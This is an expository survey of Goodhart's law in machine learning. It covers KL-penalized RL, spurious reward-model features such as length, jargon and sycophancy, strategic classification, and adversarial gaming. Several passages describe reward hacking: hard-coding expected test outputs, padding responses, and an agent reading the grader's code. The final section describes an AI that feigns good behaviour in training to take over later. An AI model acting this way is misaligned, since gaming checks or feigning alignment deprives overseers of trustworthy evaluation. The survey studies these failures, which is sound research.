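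In a causal diagram, metric manipulation removes every arrow into the metric, as when someone dips the thermometer in cold water. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes her students' grades. If she changes only some of them, the grades become less informative but not useless.

The goal doesn't get worse in any of the three diagrams. It improves when she raises a shared cause and otherwise stays the same. For it to fall, the intervention would have to affect it through a second path, such as padding that wastes the reader's time. If each unit of padding lowered quality by a quarter, the last row of the table would show −0.89 instead of 0.

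Manheim and Garrabrant argue that a regulator can run into the causal variant without any mistaken belief. Someone who chooses a windmill site by its wind speed and then builds many windmills there slows the wind and invalidates the relationship she relied on, even if she expected this. Mateusz argues instead that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding how the intervention, the target and the measure are causally related. They disagree mainly because they define failure differently. Mateusz counts a result as a failure only if it falls short of expectations and shows that the person should have acted differently. By that definition, a builder who forecast the slower wind and went ahead anyway has not failed, although her old measurements are now wrong. His definition is suited to judging her decision, but Manheim and Garrabrant's is more useful for deciding whether a measure can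 still be trusted.

### Selecting with the wrong diagram

A designer can also be wrong about the causal diagram without ever intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results non-causal effects in causal systems, because they are regressional or extremal.

Someone who selects responses by length may overlook that informativeness makes responses both longer and better, and believe that length itself improves them. Length remains a valid proxy as long as she only selects among existing responses. But if an editor has already kept only equally informative responses, length is unrelated to quality among them. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a change in regime.

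An analyst may leave out of her causal diagram an intermediate variable that adds noise. She then underestimates the regressional shortfall, and could correct her forecast by estimating the slope from data instead of deriving it from the diagram.

She may instead overlook another cause of the metric, such as the hot tea a patient drank before having his temperature taken by mouth. If the extra cause has the same distribution as the error she already assumed, it only makes the regressional effect worse. If it has a different distribution, or acts non-linearly, the failure is extremal.

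### Does sampling remove the failure?

The failure in the length model is causal by Garrabrant's test, because it disappears when we sample natural responses and select the longest instead of padding them. Padding a response doesn't improve its quality, but the average quality of the longest of n natural responses keeps rising as n grows.

The result of Garrabrant's test depends on what the sampled population already contains. Suppose that 1% of the responses the model writes without any intervention carry 6 units of padding. The correlation between length and quality barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.46. At a length of 6, however, about 99% of responses are padded, and the average quality is 0.04 instead of 3. A designer who samples very long responses will get padding without having intervened on anything. The test classifies her failure as extremal, though an intervention might have produced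 identical text. This is because the test classifies the procedure that raised the proxy, and you can't tell from a bad response alone which procedure was used.

Best-of-n only samples, so it cannot produce a causal failure in this sense. Reinforcement learning does not seem to be an intervention either, judging by the mathematics of its ideal outcome, even though it changes the model's weights.

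### The ideal trained policy only reweights

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the ideal policy under a KL penalty as a Bayesian posterior, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This policy weights the base policy's outputs by e^(r/β). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place best-of-n in the same family, with weights n·u^(n−1). In both cases the weight depends only on the reward.

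Now take two responses to the same prompt with the same reward. The policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Since this holds for every such pair,

E[G | M = m] under the new policy = E[G | M = m] under the base policy.

Optimization changes how often each reward level occurs but not the average goal within it.

Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the base policy passes honestly 3% of the time and by hard-coding the expected outputs 1% of the time. If training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps this three-to-one ratio however weak the penalty is, so at most a quarter of its responses cheat. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) proves a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. It shows that, among policies that always earn the reward, the one closest to the base policy in KL divergence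 is the base policy restricted to rewarded responses. In this example, that policy is 3.2 nats from the base policy. A policy that always cheats earns the same reward but is 4.6 nats away, so it incurs a larger penalty.

The length model shows the same preference. Let the reward be L and β = 0.5. The ideal policy raises average informativeness by 2 and the length noise e₁ by 2, so average length is 4 and average quality is 2. Its KL divergence from the base policy, measured over the model's three variables, is 4 nats. Padding every response by 4 gives the same average length with no gain in quality, and its divergence is 8 nats. After the penalty, the ideal policy scores 4 − 0.5 · 4 = 2, while the padding policy scores 4 − 0.5 · 8 = 0, the same as the base policy.

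Reweighting can still lead to severe extremal failures. In Gans's three-output example, the quality associated with the worst output's score is the same before and after training, yet the ideal policy with a small β produces that output almost every time. The equation also holds only for each prompt separately. The rescaling differs from prompt to prompt, so the relationship between reward and goal can shift when a developer pools responses to many prompts.

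### When training behaves like an intervention

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Suppose that in the length model, training can teach the network to write more words but not to be more informative. If the network can only add a fixed amount of padding p to each response, the best policy maximizes p − β·p²/2, which gives p = 1/β. At β = 0.5, it pads every response by 2 units without improving quality. The reward and the penalty haven't changed, but because of the restriction, the best policy the network can reach is now an intervention on length.

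Developers may also leave out the penalty or stop training long before it reaches an optimum. Without a penalty, the reward-maximizing policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. If training stops early, the policy it produces depends on the path that training took. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the result of Korbak and colleagues only suggests what happens in practice, and the formal convergence probably doesn't hold when early stopping replaces the penalty.

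Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. At the same average proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower goal score than best-of-n but later peaked higher. This difference doesn't prove that either method did more than reweight by reward, because the average goal score also depends on how the proxy scores are spread around their average. Suppose the goal score is 1 at a proxy score of 1, and 0 at proxy scores of 0 and 2. A policy that always has a proxy score of 1 has an average goal score of 1. A policy that has a proxy score of 0 half the time and 2 half the time has the same average proxy score but an average goal score of 0, even though the relationship between proxy and goal is the same for both policies.

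A more direct check would compare responses from the base policy and the trained policy that have the same prompt and the same score. If the trained policy's responses were worse on average, reweighting by score could not explain the difference.

Gui and colleagues found something close to this with methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and treated an existing reward model as the true judge of quality. Best-of-8 improved the win rate against the base model while hardly changing response length. Two widely used pairwise methods, DPO and IPO, nearly doubled the average length while achieving win rates similar to those of the researchers' own method, which trains the model to imitate best-of-n. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well.

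They identify a mechanism in one variant of IPO, whose objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst of n responses. Training can increase that ratio by making both less probable, as long as the worst one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability must move to other responses, and in practice much of it went to very long ones. Their method adds a term that keeps the best responses probable.

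This is good evidence that training can change a policy in ways the reward doesn't encourage. It is weaker evidence about DPO, whose optimum in theory has the same exponential form. DPO learns an implicit reward from the preference pairs, and if that reward had come to favour length, DPO could produce longer responses by correctly reweighting them according to a faulty score.

### A dog that presses the barometer

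A learning algorithm can also make the causal mistake when its reward is correct. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) uses a small simulation in which a dog decides whether to wear a coat for its walk. High air pressure produces sunshine and a high barometer reading, each with 90% reliability. The dog can go out, wait, or press a button that sets the next reading to high without affecting the pressure.

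After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in the sun and loses 8 in the rain, so it averages 5.1 points. After a press, the chance of sun is 50%, so the same choice averages zero. Waiting and pressing each subtract one point. The best strategy is to wait for a high reading, which earns about 4.1 points. Pressing whenever the reading is low earns about 2.1, less than the 3.5 that a dog could earn by ignoring the button and dressing according to the first reading.

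Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the pressure hidden. DQN learned to press the button in every run, while A2C always learned to wait. When DQN could see the pressure, it found the best strategy every time. In a second experiment, the pressure tended to persist from one period to the next. DQN again pressed in every run and earned 0.87 points, compared with 3.58 for A2C.

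Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN learns from a memory of past experiences that doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button. Genuine and forced high readings look identical in that memory, so DQN gives both the same average value. Pressing then looks better than waiting because it always produces a high reading. A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following, so if that policy presses often, the value it assigns to high readings soon falls.

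The simulation is a clear example of metric manipulation, but the algorithm's input leaves out its past actions. Ashton acknowledges that including them may be enough to solve the problem, and that A2C's success might be an artefact of this environment. The comparison also covers only two algorithms, both with default settings.

### Tracing paths from actions to rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find which variables an agent could gain from changing. These are ordinary causal diagrams with added square nodes for the agent's decisions and diamond nodes for the rewards it maximizes. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can increase its reward by controlling a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a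 reward.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its choices affect users' opinions, which affect its reward, so it may have an incentive to change those opinions. Similarly, a language model may have an incentive to change the length of its responses, because length may affect the reward model's score. A causal diagram of either system can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

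Everitt and colleagues study tampering, in which the agent changes the reward function or its input. They exclude cases where the agent exploits the reward process without changing it. If the metric is a reward model's score, padding is one of these excluded cases. It acts on an intermediary, while overwriting the score would be metric manipulation.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) diagrams reward hacking with a path from the response through its surface features to the reward model's estimate, but no path from the response to the true preference. Taken literally, this means that no change to a response could ever make it better. A realistic diagram needs a second path, from the response through its content to the true preference.

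The same paper proposes estimating the effect of true quality by assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. But templates that change only the format would instead estimate how format affects people's preferences. That is still useful, because it separates people's liking for a format from their liking for the content that usually comes with it.

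## Spurious features in reward models

A reward model may give high scores for a feature that tends to accompany quality without causing it, such as length or a confident tone. A policy can then raise its score by adding this spurious feature without improving the response. Researchers test for such features by changing one feature of a response at a time and comparing the scores. They have recently found spurious effects even in leading reward models, though the size and sometimes the direction vary by model.

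### Why training does not remove them

Suppose a reward model scores each response as a times its informativeness plus b times its length, and the two responses in every training pair differ in length by exactly as much as they differ in informativeness. The difference between their scores is then (a + b) times the difference in informativeness, so a model with a = 1 and b = 0 predicts people's choices exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. Training optimises only how well the model predicts those choices, so it doesn't favour either model, but the second adds a point for every unit of padding.

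In real data, length and informativeness don't match exactly, so enough comparisons could determine a and b if the network could measure both features exactly. But only length is easy to measure. Take the earlier model in which informativeness X makes responses longer, where X has variance 1 and length L is X plus noise of variance 1. Suppose the network also has a direct estimate S of informativeness, with an independent error of variance 1. The best guess of X from both is (S + L)/3. Length therefore counts as much as the direct estimate, however many comparisons the network learns from. This weighting is right for natural responses, but padding a response by three units raises the guess by 1 without adding any information.

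### Measuring the effect of one feature

The simplest test compares the average scores of responses with and without a feature. This can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead define a feature's effect as

E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)],

where R is the score, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same response to the prompt x, identical except that only y₁ has the feature. Normally only one version exists, so a language model has to write the other, and it usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos even when the instructions told it to change nothing else.

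Rewriting a response to change one feature can also correct its typos, which may affect its score. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite switches the feature, and the second switches it back. They then compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score. Both rewrites have lost their typos, so the effect of correcting them cancels out.

They tried this on film reviews with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of the reviews received these scores:

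| Review | Original | Feature switched | Switched back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel substantially lowers the score. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Over the whole dataset, as typos became more frequent, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the other two grew more negative.

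The double rewrite gives the right answer if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Both assumptions are plausible for typos but less so for length, since lengthening a response tends to add content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method. In one of its examples, the longer version of an answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later method, uses a language model to check whether the feature applies and which passage shows it, then to make the smallest edit that adds or removes it.

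Reber and colleagues applied their method to leading reward models of the time and found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison gave. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. An attribute's effect on the score isn't necessarily a fault, since a reward model should respond to some attributes, such as helpfulness. Checking whether it responds too strongly to an attribute also requires people's judgements of the same pairs.

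### Length

Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. To measure its effect, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions, each with two answers rewritten to differ mainly in length. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public dataset scored it. The reward models gave the longer answer a higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of judges preferred it in only 33.7%.

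This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the judges often disagreed. The published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority. If each judge had chosen a side at random, all three would have agreed on about 22, although the judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer.

Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer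 over the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

The DeBERTa model performed no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. An 8-billion-parameter model produced the padded answers in a single rewrite, so changes other than length may explain some of the drop.

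A plain correlation would not have revealed the overcorrection. Across the benchmark's varied responses, the scores of one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a correlation of +0.27 with length. This correlation also mixes responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. On the mathematics problems it was 0.08, and removing nearly all of it raised the accuracy of best-of-64 only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

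Part of the correlation between length and score may also reflect real differences in quality. According to studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and the rise levels off after about 100 tokens.

In the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, adding or removing redundant words changed most scores by less than 0.1. But this low sensitivity to padding didn't make the scores a reliable measure of content. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed.

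### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these effects in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train their reward models. When only one of two responses had list-style formatting, the annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of cases, about as often as the judges preferred it.

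In the training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, a majority of judges preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9% of cases, but the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. The models' preferences differed from the judges' on more than half of the pairs. Favouring jargon in a random 47.5% of pairs would have produced a mismatch on about 49%, so there was no sign that the models' scores depended on whether the jargon was appropriate.

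The reward models' scores also conflicted with the judges' preferences on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and in about 61% of these the answer that made many broad claims got the higher score. The researchers judged these pairs themselves because the questions required expertise in language technology. They agreed with one another much more than the paid judges did, but they knew what the study was designed to detect.

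All these percentages measure how often one version scores higher, not by how much, so they can make a small effect look large. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that had learned exactly this lead would score the jargon version higher in every otherwise identical pair. So a reward model can favour a feature more often than people do even if it has learned their preferences accurately. But this doesn't explain the jargon result, because most judges preferred the version without jargon.

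A benchmark in *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids rewriting by using real conversations. It keeps pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. Even an unbiased reward model would probably do worse than usual on these pairs, because choosing them by the person's verdict also includes cases in which that verdict was a fluke.

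### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an otherwise identical answer. A reward model capable of the task should score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Instead, all five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

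In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which confidence level scored highest. They then calculated how strongly that level correlated with the answer's correctness. To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, they chose questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt.

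| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

The DeBERTa model agreed with wrong users 63% of the time, but probably not because it preferred agreement, since it agreed with right users no more often. It had chosen the right answer to all of these questions without help, but many of those choices may have been correct by chance, and almost any change to the prompt could have reversed them.

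General-purpose language models used as judges may be more susceptible to flattery than reward models. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers about half the time, and the reward models favoured it no more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently as judges.

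### Biased labels or over-generalization

A reward model may favour a feature because annotators really prefer it. In that case the model predicts the labels correctly, but the labels don't match the goal. Alternatively, annotators may have chosen responses for other reasons, and the model learned to reward a feature that happened to occur in those responses. The model departs from its labels only in this second case. Ordinary comparisons can't easily separate the two cases, but pairs of responses rewritten to differ only in that feature can, if both people and the model judge them.

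By this test, the preference for structure came from people, while the preference for vagueness was over-generalized. The preference for jargon looks over-generalized too, but the annotators who labelled the training data did not judge the rewritten pairs, and they may have liked jargon more than the people who did. The results on confident tone don't settle which explanation applies, because Fein and colleagues compared the scores with correct answers instead of human choices. Their comparison showed that the scores departed from the goal, but not whether they departed from the labels.

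*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) attributes reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user to the preference labels. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly. If people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one with probability p, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the agreeing response's reward minus the correcting one's is log(p/(1 − p)). Agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

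This average can be negative even when people prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60. The average lead is then 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60 = −0.09, so correcting responses score slightly higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user favours a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. On these questions, best-of-n selected agreeing responses more often as n grew, and on the others it selected them less often.

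They conclude that sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, reflects people's preferences and is not a failure of reward modelling. The theorem can't establish this, because it assumes a reward model without errors. The experiment can't either, because it measured the scores but not people's preferences on the same questions. An earlier study they cite, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, provides better support. It found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

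One possible reason reward models favour agreement is that annotators who share a user's misconception choose the answer that matches their own belief. If this is common, the preference should be stronger when people label the answers to their own prompts than when someone else does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

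## Adversarial Goodhart: agents that respond to the measure

A reward model that favours long answers can mislead a developer even if nobody knows about the flaw. The problem gets worse once someone who wants high scores discovers it. Past data are then a poor guide to how often the flaw will matter, because that depends on how that person uses it. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave such adversaries out of their statistical models and list them as future work.

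### Who moves first

Adversarial Goodhart requires a regulator with a goal and a metric, and an agent that has its own goal and knows or can infer the metric. The agent need not be hostile or break any rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give someone an unintended advantage. It also says secrecy is not a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models agents who must estimate an unpublished classifier from data.

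In adversarial misalignment, the regulator offers no incentive, and the agent changes or filters the available states before the regulator selects among them. Manheim gives the example of an electricity market in which an algorithm sets prices by known criteria. A company that owns power plants can time their maintenance so that the algorithm sets prices in the company's favour. Manheim says Enron did this legally.

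An opponent can do damage just by choosing which cases the victim sees. In one of Manheim's models, the opponent knows how noisily the victim measures each case. Suppose goal values have a variance of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some cases and 2 in others. When the victim picks the highest-scoring of 100 cases, the goal value of its pick averages 2.2 if all 100 have the smaller error and 1.1 if all have the larger one. The opponent can therefore halve the average by showing the victim only noisily measured cases, without faking any measurements.

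In the cobra effects, the regulator moves first by paying for a high metric. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The cobra story is an example of the normal cobra effect. Officials wanted fewer live cobras and paid for dead ones. Before the bounty nobody bred cobras, so a dead cobra normally meant one fewer in the wild. When people began breeding cobras for the bounty, they changed a cause of the metric that had always been zero, and no earlier data could have shown the officials what would happen.

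In the non-causal cobra effect, the regulator's payment changes the agent's goal in the same way, but the agent changes only which cases the regulator can choose from. The scout who searches the world for the tallest men is an example.

### The Campbell model

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate adversarial misalignment with a model they name after Campbell's law. The regulator's metric is its goal plus an error X, and the agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by the same error:

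M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Let G_R, G_A and X be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. M_A then looks useless to the agent, because it is high when G_A and X are both high but also when both are very low. Selecting states with a high M_A therefore does not raise G_A on average.

The regulator's selection makes it useful. States with a high M_R tend to have a high X, and multiplying G_A by a positive number preserves its sign. Since G_A is independent of X and averages zero, the correlation between the agent's goal and metric is

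E[X] / √E[X²].

Over all states, E[X] and the correlation are both zero. Among the top 1% of states by M_R, E[X] is 1.88 and E[X²] is 4.10, which gives a correlation of 0.93.

In the table, the agent first removes every state with M_A below 1, which leaves about a tenth of the states. The regulator then keeps those with M_R above 3.29, a threshold that would admit 1% of the original states.

| Who selects | Average G_R | Average G_A |
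|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the regulator | 1.9 | 0 |
| The agent, then the regulator | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Manheim calls the agent's metric "a purely parasitic choice", because it is worthless without the regulator's selection. The regulator loses little here, since the two goals are unrelated. Under Garrabrant's definition, the agent and the regulator compete for the same resources, so the loss would be larger. To carry out this strategy, the agent must know both the metric and X, the regulator's error in each state, which the regulator does not know.

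For a normal X, the overall correlation is zero only if the mean μ is zero, not for any μ as Manheim and Garrabrant state. If X has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71 before any selection.

### Choosing a rule with the response in mind

Hardt and colleagues study a regulator who, unlike the one in the Campbell model, anticipates how the agent will respond. In their first example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on this basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books.

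In the game, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. A second player, Contestant, starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost, so a change is worthwhile only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision to match the correct label for the original features x. Because Jury commits to a rule before Contestant responds, this is a Stackelberg game, and in equilibrium Jury picks the rule whose decisions most often match the correct labels, given Contestant's best response.

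Suppose a school should accept pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and households would buy up to 40 books to get a child accepted. If the school announces a threshold of 50, every household with at least 10 books gets in. If it announces a threshold of 90, only households that started with at least 50 get in, and every decision is correct. The number of books still works as a measure after becoming a target, because households that start with fewer books have to buy more to reach the threshold.

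The main theorem generalizes this to separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

With such costs, Contestant moves to the accepted point with the lowest c₂ if moving is worthwhile. Jury can therefore accept every point with an equal or higher c₂ without changing anyone's outcome. The best rule is thus a threshold on c₂, so Jury only has to estimate one number from labelled examples. The theorem guarantees a rule close to the best possible under gaming, but even the best possible rule can be poor. If good and bad applicants can reach every point at the same cost, no threshold will separate them.

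For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, even if Jury knows everyone's correct label, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, however, their method beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming, even when their assumed costs were considerably wrong.

According to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), most work in this field assumes that the learner knows exactly how people will respond. In the school example, if books were half the price, a household could buy about 80, and the threshold of 90 would admit nearly everyone who already had 10 or more. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a repeated game in which the learner adjusts the rule as agents respond. It compares the learner's average loss with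 the average loss of the best fixed rule, given how agents would have responded to that rule instead.

A rule that withstands gaming can also be expensive for honest applicants. With a threshold of 50 books, a household that owns 60 is admitted without buying any, but with a threshold of 90 it has to buy 30 more. Milli, Miller and colleagues prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that any gain in the institution's utility comes with a greater burden on the people it classifies.

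Hardt and colleagues make Jury's payoff depend only on an applicant's original features, which assumes that no change the applicant makes can improve the goal. This is true of buying books that go unread, but not of a pupil who responds to an entrance test by studying. In the pupil's case, a threshold high enough to cancel the expected response would also reject some pupils who had become good enough by studying.

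### Goodhart's own model

Charles Goodhart later modeled the law formally with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In their model, a statistician predicts a number, such as a credit score, from several features of a person. She fits a linear formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it. Future applicants can then inflate their features, and each maximizes the predicted score minus the cost of manipulation.

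Suppose a model uses a single feature with a positive coefficient β, and inflating that feature by an amount a has a cost of ca²/2. The applicant gains βa from the higher prediction, so the best choice is a = β/c. This raises the predicted score by β²/c, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias, at a cost to the applicant of β²/(2c). With β = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates the feature by 0.5, which raises their score by 1 at a cost of 0.5.

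The statistician can correct this by subtracting 1 from every prediction. In equilibrium, her predictions are as accurate as they were on honest data, but the applicants still manipulate, because one who stopped would save 0.5 and lose a full point of score. Every applicant therefore ends up 0.5 worse off from manipulation that changes nobody's result.

The right correction depends on the cost of manipulation. If inflating a feature by a given percentage costs more when the feature is larger, people with high values inflate them by more, and the statistician has to reduce the coefficient instead of the intercept. With the same β and c and costs of the form c(a/x)²x/2, the corrected coefficient is 1.46. More generally, Hennessy and Goodhart propose testing each candidate formula on the old data after adding the manipulation that the formula would cause.

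This shows that manipulation alone doesn't make a measure useless. If everyone faces the same known costs, the statistician can undo the effect of manipulation exactly. She can't if costs differ between people she cannot tell apart. Suppose c is 4 for half of the applicants, whose scores rise by 1, and 2 for the rest, whose scores rise by 2. Subtracting 1.5 from every score makes the predictions right on average but leaves each one off by 0.5.

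Hennessy and Goodhart also find that, from society's point of view, the statistician relies too heavily on the features. Statisticians often shrink coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and smaller coefficients also give applicants less reason to manipulate. Because the statistician doesn't bear the applicants' costs, she shrinks the coefficients less than a planner who counted those costs would.

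### More than one agent

Both of these models assume that a leader commits to a rule and that the training data predate any gaming. Manheim's paper on multiparty failures drops these assumptions. He counts as a failure any case in which an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome because of what others do, whether or not anyone intended harm. He offers toy models instead of solved games, so there is no equilibrium to compare with those above. He mainly argues that an agent must rely on a simplified model of the others, who can exploit its mistakes or trigger them by accident.

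He uses poker to show how quickly the simplification becomes necessary. Two-player Texas Hold'em without betting has about 3 trillion possible situations. Even restricted betting raises this to around 10^18, because the players can bet in so many sequences. Each player also has to interpret the other's bets and allow for bluffs.

These failures can occur with very simple agents, even when their goals don't conflict. In one case Manheim cites, two automatic pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. If one seller matches its rival's price each round and the rival then charges 30% more, a $50 book passes $20 million after 50 rounds.

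The opponents Manheim describes can also corrupt the data or the metric itself. A trader can place orders and quickly cancel them to suggest demand that doesn't exist, or hide real trades by making them privately. Someone with access to a victim's stored labels can change a few of them, which may be enough to badly damage a classifier. The corrections described by Hardt and colleagues and by Hennessy and Goodhart would fail here because they start from examples that haven't been manipulated.

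### Garrabrant's two AI cases

In a 2017 post, Garrabrant applies the adversarial variant to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The designers want a system that always does what people want, and their proxy is whether it does so in training, when it cannot take over. A system with a different goal that understands its situation has a reason to score well on this proxy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that artificial general intelligence trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively.

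Stricter testing may make this problem worse. Suppose one candidate system in 1,000 is a pretender that never fails a test, while each honest system fails one test in 1,000 by accident. If the developer keeps only systems that pass 1,000 tests in a row, 0.3% of those kept are pretenders. If she requires 10,000 passes in a row, 96% are pretenders. This happens because pretenders do better on the tests than honest systems. If they made as many accidental mistakes, their share would stay at 0.1% however many tests she ran.

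Garrabrant's other case concerns the universal prior, which is part of an idealized prediction method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those that predict wrongly. The goal is to predict well forever, but the method can only check past predictions. Some programs might predict well for a while to gain influence and later use their predictions to manipulate the world, but only if they contained something that pursues goals, such as a simulated agent. Because the method considers every program, it will include some of this kind, but they may not have enough weight to matter.

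In both cases, a search produces its own adversary. This is an instance of a broader problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which the parts of a single agent work against each other.

### When is a trained policy an adversary?

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure adversarial when an optimizer actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Its examples include a language model that learned from preference training to go along with ambiguous requests instead of questioning them, and a coding agent that reads the source code of the program that checks its work and extracts the expected outputs.

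The agreeable model may have no goal of its own and no representation of the grader. Training made agreeing responses more probable because they scored well, and the developer chose to run that training. The paper suggests that the training signal acts as the adversary here. On that reading, almost any overoptimization would be adversarial, and the word would no longer distinguish cases with a second agent.

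The coding agent is different because it has to represent something about the grader to find and use the grader's code. It may want only to pass, which is enough for the normal cobra effect, where the agent's goal can be just the metric that the regulator rewards. Garrabrant's two cases require a further goal that a high score helps to achieve.

| | No goal beyond the score | A further goal |
|---|---|---|
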